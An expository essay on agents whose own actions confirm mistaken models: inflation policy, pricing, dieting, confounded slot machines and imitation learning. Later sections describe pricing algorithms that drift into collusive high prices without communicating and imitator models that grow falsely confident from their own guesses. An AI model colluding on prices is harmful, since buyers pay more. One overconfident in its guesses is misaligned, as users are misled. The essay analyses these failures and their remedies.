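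The assumption of stationarity fails because the line relating unemployment to inflation shifts whenever policy does. This performative effect is visible while the government is still learning. In the example, the intercept rises from 5 to 7.5 and then to 8.75, each time just after the target has gone up. Lucas noticed that forecasters in practice also routinely adjusted the constant terms in their equations. If an agent has to keep correcting a constant, and the corrections follow its own changes of policy, it has good reason to suspect that its model leaves out something that responds to what it does. Once the government reaches equilibrium, however, the corrections stop, and it no longer has this evidence that something is missing.

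### Why the government never runs the test

A government in this position sees no reason to experiment, because its forecasts are accurate and it calculates that a period of zero inflation would double its loss. It therefore keeps its mistaken belief, since only a different policy would produce the data that show the belief to be wrong.

A small experiment would add little to the government's expected loss, though. Suppose the government announces that it will alternate between inflation targets of 4.5% and 5.5%. Its model predicts a loss of 50.5 at either target, against 50 if it keeps its current one, so it should expect the experiment to raise its loss by about 1%. The model also predicts unemployment of 5.5% at the lower target and 4.5% at the higher one. If the public believes the announcements, unemployment will average 5% at both. With shocks of the size assumed here, ten periods at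 each target would be enough to tell whether the model's prediction is right. In practice, wages and expectations adjust more slowly, so a real central bank would need far longer, and the public would have to believe its announcements.

The announcement is essential. If the government changed the target in secret, by coin toss, the public would go on expecting 5%, and unemployment would come out at 5.5% and 4.5%, just as the false model predicts. Random variation in an action can thus strengthen a false belief when what matters is the effect of a rule that other people know about. (Some learners with a wrong causal graph experiment all the time and still go wrong.)

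### Escape by accident

The government has no reason to leave equilibrium, but chance can push it away. Ordinary least squares weights all observations equally, so after many years the estimates settle down and a run of odd data hardly moves them. Sargent's government suspects that the economy is changing, so it discounts old data at a constant rate, called the gain. With a gain of 0.025, the value in the book, its memory is about 40 periods long. Its estimates therefore never settle completely, and an unusual run of shocks occasionally pushes them far from equilibrium.

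A small push can be enough, as in this example with illustrative numbers. Inflation is at 5% when, by chance, surprise inflation coincides for a while with bad luck in employment, so the government estimates a slope of −0.8 instead of −1. Inflation now looks slightly less useful, so the government lowers its target to 4.4%. The public expects the lower rate, so average unemployment stays at 5%. The records now include a fall in inflation with no rise in unemployment, which is the evidence that was missing. If the government re-estimates its line at intervals, giving the newest batch of data half the weight, the slope flattens to −0.44 and the target drops to 2.6%. After one more round, the slope is −0.07 and the target is 0.4%.

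In-Koo Cho, Noah Williams and Thomas Sargent analysed such episodes in *Escaping Nash Inflation* (2002). The "Nash inflation" of the title is the 5% rate, at which the government and the public are each responding as well as they can to the other. An escape does not require a large shock or a change in the government's methods, because the government's response to a fluke has the same effect as an announced experiment, which the government would never have chosen to run.

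The government's model still omits expectations, so the government has reached a good policy without understanding why it is good. When inflation has been close to zero for long enough, the old data carry little weight in the government's estimates, and surprises again account for nearly all the variation in inflation. The fitted slope returns towards −1, and inflation slowly rises until the next escape. In earlier simulations by Christopher Sims and Heetaik Chung, governments that discounted old data differently escaped once and then apparently stayed at low inflation permanently. Sargent and Williams later traced the difference to each government's assumptions about how the economy drifts.

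Sargent wanted to explain why American inflation rose into the 1970s and then fell abruptly in the early 1980s, when Paul Volcker chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In *Shocks and Government Beliefs*, Sargent, Williams and Zha (2004) estimated a model of this kind on post-war data. They attribute the rise to shocks in the 1970s that led policymakers to misjudge the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. They also find that by the early 1980s policymakers' beliefs had changed enough to explain Volcker's policy.

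The simple version with two variables does much worse. When QuantEcon fitted it to actual monthly figures, regressing unemployment on inflation, the recommended target never rose above 2% before 1985, but actual inflation peaked at 14.8%. In his book, Sargent also rejects this version for the historical data and prefers one that regresses inflation on unemployment and includes past values of both. So the theory can reproduce the history, but only if the government is assumed to use the right model, and that model was chosen after the history was known.

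### A success that looked like good luck

Sargent and Williams returned to the subject in 2025 to explain why the Federal Reserve was slow to respond to inflation after the pandemic. Bordo and Levy (2022) say the Fed called the inflation transitory during 2021 and changed its view only in December. According to *Learning and Anchoring*, the Fed first raised its interest rate in March 2022, three months before inflation peaked at 9.1%.

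QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* reproduces the main analysis with public data. It builds an artificial Fed that predicts inflation with the equation

inflation = α + ρ × last quarter's inflation + κ × output gap + error

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below the level it can sustain. The coefficient ρ measures how persistent inflation is, and κ measures how strongly inflation responds to the output gap. Each quarter the artificial Fed re-estimates the coefficients with a gain of 0.03. It then sets the interest rate as if they would never change, trying to keep inflation near 2% and the output gap near zero without changing the rate abruptly.

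The estimate of ρ is close to 1 through the 1970s and 1980s, so a burst of inflation looks likely to last for years. It drifts down from the mid-1980s and is lowest after 2008. The estimate of κ falls towards zero during the 2010s. Together, these low estimates imply that a burst of inflation will fade on its own and that slowing the economy would do little to speed this up, so the sensible policy is to wait. Sargent and Williams give another reason for delay, which the lecture leaves out of its simulation. The figures available at the time showed more slack in the economy than later revisions did.

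From 1991 to 2025, the artificial Fed's recommended rate has a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each recommendation starts from the previous quarter's actual rate and the artificial Fed's objective penalizes large changes. It would therefore stay fairly close to the real Fed even with quite different beliefs.

A comparison with older beliefs is more informative. QuantEcon froze the coefficients at their values in early 2000, when inflation still looked persistent, and recomputed the recommendations. The recommended rates rise well above 4% in 2021, before the real Fed had raised rates at all. Both sets of recommendations use the same actual rates as starting points and the same goals, so only the beliefs can explain the difference. But the lecture, following the paper, switches learning off during 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic data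 are extreme outliers, so the artificial Fed could not have updated its beliefs in 2021. The simulation shows that waiting was the best policy for someone who held the beliefs of 2019, but it does not show how fast a sensible learner would have given them up.

Those beliefs may themselves have been a product of earlier policy. Sargent and Williams suppose that the true economy is one in which inflation depends on expected future inflation, past inflation and the output gap, while the Fed raises its rate by φ points for each point of inflation. Let λ be the share of this quarter's inflation that people can expect to remain next quarter. With QuantEcon's parameter values, λ solves

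0.99λ³ − 2.09λ² + (1.5 + 0.1φ)λ − 0.5 = 0

Solving this for several values of φ gives the following figures.

| Rate increase per point of inflation (φ) | Share of inflation left after one quarter (λ) | Share left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.99 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 6% |

Every row describes the same economy under a different Fed policy. Sargent and Williams prove that λ always falls as φ rises, provided policy is firm enough to determine a single path for inflation. They also prove that a more vigorous policy lowers the estimated κ, although this result requires that past inflation matters little and that policy is already fairly aggressive. When something pushes prices up, a vigorous Fed raises its rate and output falls. High inflation then tends to coincide with a weak economy, which masks the tendency of a strong economy to raise inflation,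 much as the thermostat masked the effect of heating.

From the 1980s onwards, a Fed that fought inflation hard would have produced data in which inflation was brief and had little to do with the state of the economy. As long as the Fed kept fighting inflation, its simple equation and the true model would fit the data equally well. The two give different predictions for a gentler policy, but the Fed had no reason to try one until it came to believe that doing so was safe.

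The learning method made this worse. With a gain of 0.03, data from before 2000 had less than 9% of the weight in the estimates by the end of 2019. Discounting old data helped Sargent's earlier government escape a bad equilibrium, but here it gave little weight to the evidence from the last time inflation was hard to stop.

### Other explanations for the same inflation

Cochrane (2022) argues in *Inflation Past, Present and Future* that the inflation came from a fiscal shock, meaning government spending and borrowing. The published chapter describes about $5 trillion of support during the pandemic. On this account, the Fed's equation left out the main cause, and the Fed's beliefs about ρ and κ had little to do with how the inflation started.

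Whether the Fed's delay did harm depends on how people form expectations. In a blog post in April 2022, Cochrane considered an economy with 5.5% inflation, an interest rate of 0.33% and no further shocks, and asked whether inflation would fade or keep growing. If people look ahead, it fades, though slowly because firms do not change all their prices at once, and the Fed's patience was defensible. If people extrapolate from past inflation, it spirals upwards until the Fed raises its rate sharply. Inflation fell to 2.3% in April 2025, before rising again to 3.7% by September 2026. But the Fed had raised its rate aggressively in the meantime, so nobody saw what inflation would have done without those increases.

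The Fed's rule may also have changed for reasons unrelated to any estimate. In 2020 it announced that it would aim for 2% inflation on average, which allows inflation above 2% after years below it. Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025) estimate that after 2020 the Fed responded strongly to average inflation and no longer to the current rate, and show that such a rule delays the response to a large surge in demand. QuantEcon concludes that the slow response reflected a change in beliefs, not objectives, but its simulation can't establish this because it keeps the objectives fixed.

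The Phillips curve may also have been curved all along rather than flat. QuantEcon shows that since 2008 the plot of inflation against unemployment has been roughly L-shaped, flat when unemployment is moderate or high and nearly vertical when it is low. If the curve has this shape, data from years with plenty of slack would reveal nothing about the steep part. But the plot would look the same if supply disruptions happened to coincide with low unemployment. *The Bones and Shapes of the Phillips Curve* (2025) treats as an open question whether the slope changed permanently or extreme conditions temporarily steepened it.

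Economists disagree about whether inflation expectations moved. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2025), in *Inflation, Expectations and Monetary Policy*, think unanchored expectations (those not tied to the Fed's target) can explain much of the surge in inflation when combined with supply shocks. Storm, in *The art of paradigm maintenance*, notes that the standard measures of long-run expectations did not rise in 2021 and 2022, which gave central banks a respectable argument for acting slowly. Hajdini, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Inflation Since the Pandemic*, a review by Federal Reserve economists, attribute the surge to a mixture of supply, demand, fiscal stimulus and easy money.

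We have only one history to test these accounts against, and in it the Fed's beliefs, its stated goals, government spending and world supply all changed within about two years. The self-confirming account is especially hard to test because it implies that data from before 2020 could not have distinguished the Fed's model from the true one. The case for it therefore rests on the few years since, when the other factors were changing too. The theorem about λ holds within its model, but the account seems plausible to me only as part of the explanation for what happened in 2021.

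The harm was large, whatever the cause. Reis (2026) calculates that between the start of 2021 and the end of 2024, US prices rose 10 percentage points more than the Fed's target implied.

A central bank that suspects this trap can test for it without loosening its policy. It can keep a separate estimate from periods or countries with weaker policy, and check whether its preferred action would still be sensible if that estimate were right. In 2021 the bank could have used the coefficients from 2000, which implied raising the rate at once. However, a bank that always gave weight to the 1970s might also have raised rates needlessly during the calm years.

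## Sellers and dieters who fit the wrong causal graph to their own choices

The government in Sargent's example kept its false belief because it never tried announcing a different inflation target to see what happened. But experimenting more helps only an agent that can believe what the experiments show. Many agents have a misspecified model, meaning one that no setting of its parameters would make true. A shop may assume that demand follows a straight line, or that its sales depend only on its own price. Such an agent can experiment for ever and stay wrong, and its false beliefs will depend on its actions.

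### The closest wrong model

Suppose a coin lands heads two times in three, and an observer is sure that the chance of heads is either 4/5 or 1/2. (The numbers come from Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*.) Each toss multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the result. In the long run, the odds favour the hypothesis with the smaller Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. If the true probability of each result y is q(y) and a model's probability is p(y), the divergence is

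D = Σ q(y) × ln[q(y)/p(y)]

with the sum taken over all possible results. It is zero if the model matches the truth and positive otherwise. Here it is 0.049 for the hypothesis of 4/5 and 0.057 for 1/2. After some tens of thousands of tosses, the observer will therefore be practically certain that the chance of heads is 4/5. The statistician Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966.

An observer using Bayes' rule won't learn that both hypotheses are false, even from absurd data, as Liang points out in a similar example. If the coin landed heads every time, the observer would become certain that the chance of heads is 4/5 and keep expecting one tail in five flips.

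An agent's data also depend on its actions. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) therefore weight the divergence by how often the agent takes each action. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent acts optimally given its belief, and it believes the model in its family that comes closest to the data its actions produce. They prove that a Bayesian learner's behaviour can settle only on such an equilibrium. A self-confirming equilibrium is the special case in which the family contains the true model but the agent's actions never reveal it.

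### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose a shop has no costs and sells (12 − p)² units at any price p up to 12. Its revenue is highest at a price of 4, where it sells 64 units and earns 256. The shop believes demand is a straight line and fits one by least squares, which minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence when the noise in sales is normal with a constant variance. It varies its price slightly around the usual level, so the fitted line is close to the tangent to the demand curve at the usual price.

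| Usual price | Fitted demand | Best price according to the line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 140 − 20p | 3.5 |
| 4 | 128 − 16p | 4 |
| 8 | 80 − 8p | 5 |

The shop fits a different demand line at each price, but if it relies on recent data, it reaches the correct price. It moves from 8 to 5, then to 4.25 and soon to 4. This is a Berk-Nash equilibrium in which the model is false but the price is correct. The line fitted at 4 implies that nobody would buy at 8, where the shop would sell 16 units, but the shop needs only the slope near its own price.

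If the shop experiments more widely, trying every price from 0 to 12 equally often, the fitted line is 120 − 12p, and the best price on it is 5. The shop expects revenue of 300 and gets 245. The wider data lead to a worse decision because one line can't fit both the steep part of the curve and the flat part well. With the same data, a shop that ignored the line and compared average revenue at each price would have found the best price.

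Esponda and Pouzo find a similar contrast among workers who misunderstand a progressive income tax. Some workers think the tax on an extra pound is the same at every income. They still estimate that tax correctly around their own income, so they work the right amount. Others think the tax on an extra pound equals their average tax rate, which is lower, so they work too much.

In another of their examples, the seller never settles on a price, because whichever of two prices it charges, it eventually expects to earn more from the other. On average, it sells 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10. It believes that demand is a − bp, where p is the price, a is between 33 and 40, and b is between 3 and 3.5. The line through both points, 42 − 4p, is outside these limits. If the seller charges only 2, it earns 68, and the only permitted line that fits its sales is 40 − 3p, which predicts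 revenue of 100 at a price of 10. If it charges only 10, it earns 20, and every permitted line that fits its sales predicts revenue of more than 50 at a price of 2.

In the only equilibrium, the seller mixes prices, charging 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other. The closest line then predicts equal revenue from both prices. The seller keeps trying both forever, yet always expects to sell 6.7 units at a price of 10, when it actually sells 2. Average revenue is only slightly lower, at 66.7 instead of 68, but more data will not remove the loss. The seller could discover the error by checking its forecasts separately at each price, but updating within the family does not include this check.

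### The dieter's dilemma

The shop misjudged a curve within a correct causal graph, but *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler, 2017) describes a dieter whose graph itself is wrong. Each day he decides whether to take a supplement, but he is healthy on half of all days either way. A chemical in his blood is at an abnormal level only when he is unhealthy and has not taken the supplement. The true graph is therefore supplement → chemical ← health, but the dieter believes it is supplement → chemical → health.

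He estimates each arrow in his graph from unlimited data and combines the results. Let p be the share of days he takes the supplement.

1. The chemical is normal on every day with the supplement and on half of the days without it.
2. He is never healthy when the chemical is abnormal. Days with a normal level consist of all the healthy days, which are half of the total, and the unhealthy days on which he took the supplement, which are p/2 of the total. So when the level is normal, he is healthy with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5p), or 1/(1 + p).
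3. He concludes that his chance of being healthy is 1/(1 + p) with the supplement and half of that without it.

The apparent benefit is therefore 1/(2(1 + p)), although the true benefit is zero.

| Share of days with the supplement | Chance of health when the chemical is normal | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 100% | 50 points |
| 25% | 80% | 40 points |
| All | 50% | 25 points |

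The supplement hides the sign of illness, so as he takes it more often, more of his unhealthy days have a normal reading. A normal reading then becomes weaker evidence of health, and the benefit appears to shrink.

Suppose a day's supplement costs the dieter 0.4, on a scale where a healthy day is worth 1. If he hardly ever takes it, it seems worth about 0.5, so he has reason to take it more often. If he always takes it, it seems worth 0.25, so he has reason to stop. When he takes it on a quarter of days, it seems worth exactly what it costs, and he has no reason to change. Spiegler calls this a personal equilibrium, in which every action the agent takes is best given the beliefs he forms by fitting his graph to data from his own behaviour. For any cost k between 0.25 and 0.5, the equilibrium share of days on which he takes the supplement is (1 − 2k)/(2k). He wastes 0.5 − k per day on average,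 so within this range he wastes more when the supplement is cheaper.

The dieter's choices are unrelated to his health, so his own history is as good as a randomised trial. If he compared days with and without the supplement, he would find that he was healthy on half of each. Spiegler suggests that the dieter doesn't make this comparison because his model draws his attention to other correlations, or because health is hard to measure and he uses the chemical's level as a substitute. The data also contradict his graph's implication that the supplement makes no difference to health once the chemical's level is fixed. Among days with a normal level, he is healthy on all of those without the supplement and only half of those with it.

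### Errors that grow or correct themselves

The dieter's error weakens as he acts on it, but a firm's error grows in Ellis and Thysen (2021), *Subjective Causality in Choice*. The firm believes that education makes workers productive, when ability is the real cause. If some able applicants are more likely to be educated than any of the less able ones, the apparent return to education rises with the share of educated people among the firm's hires. The firm responds by hiring a larger share of educated people, which makes education look even more valuable.

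Acting on a false belief can also make it harmless. Spiegler (2021), in *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality*, considers people who forecast inflation from the growth of the money supply. They think employment is an independent cause of inflation, but in the example inflation affects employment. If their forecasts have no effect on employment, and the random shocks to inflation and employment are equally large, they forecast only half of the inflation that money growth will cause. This is because they estimate the effect of money growth with employment held fixed, although employment moves with inflation.

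If only surprise inflation affects employment, as in the theory of the natural rate, then employment really is unrelated to money growth, as people had assumed. Their forecasts are correct even though their graph still has an arrow pointing the wrong way. An economist who used the same graph only to comment from outside could still make wrong forecasts.

### Sellers whose prices move together

Many online shops let software set their prices, and such software often learns as if the shop had no competitors. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers with no costs, each facing this demand:

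sales = 0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price

When both sellers charge the competitive price, 0.4, neither can gain by changing its price alone. A single owner of both shops would charge the monopoly price, 0.8.

Suppose each seller fits a line that leaves out the rival's price. Hansen and colleagues work out two extreme cases in their online appendix. If the two prices vary independently, the rival's price only adds noise. Each seller correctly estimates a slope of −0.9 and, in the long run, charges 0.4 despite its incomplete model. If the prices always move together, the rival's price is a hidden confounder. Each time a seller raises its price by 0.1, it loses 0.09 in sales but gains 0.06 because the rival has raised its price too. The seller therefore estimates a slope of −0.3, underestimates how much buyers care about price, and charges 0.8.

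The same algebra covers intermediate cases. If the rival's price changes by r on average when a seller's own price changes by one, both prices can settle at 0.48/(1.2 − 0.6r). This is 0.53 when r is 0.5. When r is −0.5, meaning the prices tend to move in opposite directions, it is 0.32, which is below the competitive level.

At a price of 0.8, buyers pay twice the competitive price and buy a third less, while each seller's profit rises from 0.144 to 0.192. Either seller could increase its profit to 0.256 by cutting its price to 0.53 while the other stayed at 0.8. Neither knows this, because neither has any record of a price cut that its rival did not match.

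The sellers do not communicate, but their prices can move together because they explore in the same way. Hansen and colleagues used a standard learning algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". It gives each price a score, the average profit at that price plus a bonus that is larger for prices it has rarely tried, and charges the price with the highest score. It explores without any randomness, except to break ties. Suppose there are only two prices, high and low, and no noise in demand. In the first two periods, each seller tries each price once. Because the sellers are identical, their records now match, so they make the same choice in the third period and in every later one. From then on, each seller only observes the profit when both charge the high price or both charge the low one. Both earn more when they charge the high price together, so the share of periods with the low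 price falls towards zero.

Noise in demand can break this synchrony. In simulations with 91 possible prices and 2 million periods, the outcome depended on how noisy each profit reading was.

| Noise in each profit reading | Median price | Runs with the two prices within 0.01 of each other |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ±10 | 0.47 | 3% |
| Up to ±1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| Up to ±0.1 | 0.75 | 69% |

So better data made the sellers more wrong about demand. Hansen and colleagues also tried an algorithm that chooses a price at random 1% of the time and otherwise charges whichever price has the highest average profit so far. With this algorithm, the median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every level of noise. Both algorithms experiment, but only the random choices are sure to be independent of what the rival is doing.

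The evidence from real markets is much weaker. Hansen and colleagues looked at the two leading sellers of 830 popular products on Amazon. Where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews, the two sellers' prices were more closely correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits their account, but they could not observe the sellers' algorithms, costs or sales, and they don't claim it explains the pattern.

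The outcome also depends on which parts of the demand line a seller thinks it already knows. William Cooper and colleagues studied this in 2015 with sellers that repeatedly fit a line and charge the best price on it. If the sellers know the true effect of their own price and estimate only the intercept, prices converge to the competitive level. If they know the intercept and estimate only the slope, prices converge to the monopoly level. In the market above, a seller that is sure of the intercept of 0.48 attributes all other variation in demand to its own price. When both sellers charge the same price, it always estimates a slope of −0.3, even if neither price ever changes.

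### What newer studies dispute

Cooper and colleagues also showed that if sellers estimate both numbers, prices can end up above, at or below the competitive level, depending on the starting history. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) examines which outcome to expect from an ordinary start. In its model, sellers first charge independent random prices for a while, then stop experimenting and repeatedly fit a line to their whole history.

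Suppose the competitive price is 2/3, the monopoly price is 1, and both sellers begin with random prices around 0.5. The early prices are uncorrelated, so each seller correctly concludes that it should charge more. Both raise their prices at about the same time. Each seller's price history now contains low prices from when its rival charged less and higher prices from when its rival charged more, so buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Both sellers raise their prices again, which strengthens the correlation between their prices.

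Baek and colleagues prove that if both sellers explore around the same price below 2/3, with little variation, they eventually climb to the monopoly price. If they explore around a price between 2/3 and 1, they stay there. At least a quarter of all possible pairs of average starting prices guarantee a result above the competitive price. Wider initial exploration brings the final prices closer to the competitive level. In simulations based on the Boston rental market, with varied products and curved demand, rents also ended above the competitive level. The gap was largest when firms had started with similar prices on the same side of that level.

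Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, consider such outcomes brittle. In their model, two sellers keep adding random amounts to their prices, though these amounts may shrink over time. If the amounts shrink at the same rate for both sellers, prices can settle at many different levels, mostly above the competitive one. But if one seller experiments much more than the other, prices cluster around the competitive level. The seller that experiments more learns the best response to its rival, because its own price variation outweighs any correlation with the rival's prices. The other generally keeps losing revenue, so each seller has a reason to experiment more than the other. If both keep experimenting at a constant rate, prices converge to the competitive level, but both bear a permanent cost from charging prices they don't think are best.

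A seller that includes its rival's price in its model learns the true demand and can gradually stop experimenting. Wu and Zeevi show that it earns more than a seller that ignores its rival, whether or not the rival does the same. They conclude that sellers would choose to model their rivals, and that ignoring them does not reliably lead to high prices.

The two papers' theorems are compatible, and both imply that constant, independent experimentation leads to competitive prices. Baek and colleagues cite two other recent papers with the same result. The two papers differ on what real sellers do. Wu and Zeevi's ranking of the two types assumes that sellers who ignore their rivals experiment forever. If these sellers stop after an initial period, as Baek and colleagues assume, both may earn more than the competitive profit and have little reason to change their method. Wu and Zeevi think sellers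 are unlikely to experiment in the same way without coordinating, but shops that buy the same software might do so unintentionally. Neither paper has data on how real pricing software experiments, so it is unknown how common prices above the competitive level are.

A seller that can't see its rival's prices can still test for the problem by adding a small random amount to its own price each day and estimating the effect on sales from those random amounts alone. In Hansen and colleagues' market, with both prices moving together near 0.8, this would give a slope of about −0.9 instead of the −0.3 in the seller's past data, provided the rival did not match each change within the day. The seller could tell from the difference that something missing from its model had been moving with its price.

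## Gamblers and imitators whose own choices carry hidden information

The sellers who ignored their rivals left out a variable they could have looked up. An agent may also leave out an influence on its own decisions that it doesn't notice, such as tiredness, habit or the way the options are presented. If that influence also affects the result, it is a hidden confounder, and causal sufficiency fails because of how the agent decides.

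### A casino that pays gamblers half of what inspectors find

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a hypothetical casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. The casino has learned that two conditions together determine which machine a gambler plays: whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. The gamblers don't realise that these conditions influence them. Sober gamblers pick M1 when the lights are steady and M2 when they blink, and drunk gamblers do the reverse. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half the time for drunk and sober gamblers alike.

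The machines have sensors that detect drunkenness, and the casino sets the chances of winning as follows. The gambler's natural choice is in bold.

| | Sober, steady lights | Sober, blinking lights | Drunk, steady lights | Drunk, blinking lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | **10%** | 50% | 40% | **20%** |
| M2 | 50% | **10%** | **20%** | 40% |

Each column describes a quarter of all plays, so gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time, the average of the four bold figures. Each row averages 30%, so a gambler who chose by coin toss, or always played the same machine, would win 30% of the time.

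In the story, the law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. State inspectors recruit gamblers from the casino floor, send them to machines at random, and find that both machines pay out exactly 30% of the time. The trial correctly measures how often people win when their machine is assigned at random, but the casino's customers choose their own machines and win only 15% of the time.

If nothing affected both the choice and the payout, people who chose M1 themselves would win as often as people assigned to it by a coin toss. The gap between the two win rates, 15% and 30%, is therefore evidence of a hidden confounder, although it doesn't show what the confounder is.

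### The first inclination as evidence

In every column of the table, the better machine is the one the gambler is not inclined to play. A gambler who notices which machine they are about to play, and then plays the other one, wins 45% of the time. The inspectors' trial doesn't reveal this because it compares the machines' average payouts, which suggest that the choice of machine makes no difference. Standard learning algorithms also compare average payouts, so they reach the same conclusion.

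| Rule | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Follow the first inclination | 15% |
| Toss a coin, or always play the same machine | 30% |
| Go against the first inclination | 45% |

Even a gambler who knew the whole payout table and both hidden conditions could not beat 45%. The inclination contains all the information about those conditions that matters for the choice, and the gambler can use it without knowing what the conditions are.

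To apply this rule, the gambler needs to know how often people who were about to play M1 would win on M2. With two machines, this follows from the figures above. Half of all gamblers are inclined towards M2, and they win 15% of the time on it. The trial sent both kinds of gambler to M2, so its 30% is the average of that 15% and the unknown rate x for people inclined towards M1:

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5x, so x = 0.45

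With more machines, this calculation has too many unknowns, so the learner must experiment separately within each group by noting the inclination first and then choosing the machine at random.

Bareinboim and colleagues simulated runs of 1,000 plays. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, fell about 150 expected wins short of the best possible play. Choosing by coin toss would have done equally well. When the algorithm kept separate records for each inclination, it fell 11 wins short, and when it also started with data on natural play, it fell about one short.

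The result also holds when the two machines are not tied. In a second version of the casino, gamblers who follow their inclination win 40% of the time on M1 and 15% on M2, so M1 looks better. A randomised trial would favour M2, by 37.5% to 35%. Going against the inclination again wins 45% of the time, which is better than always playing either machine.

The first inclination is useful only if the best action depends on the hidden condition. In the clinic whose records left out age, a physician's inclination reveals whether the patient is in the oldest fifth. But treatment 0 is at least as good as treatment 1 at every age, so a randomised trial would find the best policy without this information. Bareinboim and colleagues also warn that some extra variables are unsuitable for this purpose. Holding a collider fixed, for instance, makes its unrelated causes look related.

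The inclination must also keep the same relationship to the hidden condition. A gambler who has played against instinct for months may begin to feel drawn to the other machine, and further training can change what an AI system is inclined to do. Earlier records of inclinations would then be misleading. The casino example is invented, with payouts chosen to make the effect large, so it proves that a sound trial can miss the best policy but not that this happens often in real trials.

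### An imitator that mistakes its guess for knowledge

The gamblers overlook information that their choices carry. An imitator can make the opposite mistake and read information into a choice that carries none. In the example of the prize and the frog, the model did this when it opened a box at random and became certain that the prize was inside.

Ortega and colleagues give an example in which feedback often doesn't correct this mistake. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. An expert knows which machine is best and plays it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model is given all these probabilities but not which machine is best, so it starts by assigning each machine a 20% chance of being the best.

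Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. If it treats this play as though the expert had made it, it weights each hypothesis by the probability of both the play and the loss:

- If machine 3 is the best, the weight is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.
- If another given machine is the best, the weight is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075.

There are four other machines, so the probability the model assigns to machine 3 being the best rises to 0.15/(0.15 + 4 × 0.075), or one third, even though the model has just lost on that machine.

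If the model treats the play as an intervention, do(A=3), the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out, because which machine is best had no effect on what the model played. The weights are then 0.25 and 0.75, and the belief falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or about 8%. The gap widens if the model keeps losing on machine 3.

| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Belief in machine 3 if the model treats its plays as the expert's | Belief in machine 3 if the model treats its plays as interventions |
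|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.3% |

In the middle column, each play of machine 3 multiplies its odds against any other machine by six, and each loss divides them by only three. In one run by Ortega and colleagues, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and never tried the best machine. In the runs where plays counted as interventions, the model tried several machines and then mostly played the best one.

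They show only three runs of each kind, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran many more simulations of a similar game in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. In some settings, the imitator kept playing the machine it had first picked at random, and after 2,000 rounds it was still right only one time in five. A slight change in the settings could make a successful imitator fail.

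The example's arithmetic explains these sudden changes. A false belief can sustain itself if the expert favours the best machine over each other machine by a larger factor than the feedback favours the right answer over the wrong one, and here the factors are 6 and 3. If the expert played the best machine with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.15, the first factor would be about 2.7, which is below 3, and the feedback would eventually lead the model to the best machine. A careless expert is therefore safer to imitate in this way than a good one. Swamy and colleagues likewise found that the imitator succeeded over a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes.

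Language models learn from text by people who knew things that the text does not contain. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to guess who wrote a research paper and writes "Maxwell". People who name Maxwell as the author are usually right, so the model continues the text as if its own guess were true. The paper also describes a model that imitates a stock trader with private information. The imitator predicts a profit from every trade but makes a loss on half of them. A larger model or more data of the same kind would not help, because the model already predicts the real trader's results perfectly.

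### Repairs with and without an expert

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that they call counterfactual teaching. In the game with five machines, each round works like this:

1. The expert knows which machine is best, but the model does not.
2. The model predicts which machine the expert would play, and then plays a machine drawn at random from its own prediction.
3. The expert reveals which machine it would have played, and the model receives a larger penalty the less probability it gave to that machine.
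4. The model sees whether its own play won, and the game continues from there.

The model's past plays are now connected to the best machine only through the results it has seen, so it learns to draw conclusions from the results and not from the plays.

The method requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and can answer throughout training. Recordings of experts are not enough, however many there are. If the recorded expert played machine 3 and the model plays machine 2, the recording does not show whether machine 2 would have paid out, and another recording that begins with machine 2 may come from a game with a different best machine. Ortega and colleagues therefore call learning from recordings alone an open problem, though they add that it hardly matters when the model's observations already reveal the hidden fact.

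The model can also train on the results of its own actions. Swamy and colleagues prove that such training can match the expert's average performance in the long run, even if the model cannot question the expert. Their proof requires that the feedback eventually reveals the hidden fact and that early mistakes can be undone.

Douglas and colleagues tested this kind of retraining with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. The first ten digits of its code never change and the last five are random. The experts know the full code, so in their games the lock opens as soon as they set the last switches. A small model trained on these games learned the ten fixed digits, guessed the other five, and predicted that its guesses would open the lock.

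The researchers then retrained it on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. This reduced its false confidence, and the divergence between its forecasts of success and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18. But it opened only 17.1% of the locks, up from 16.3%, because it still had no information about the last five digits.

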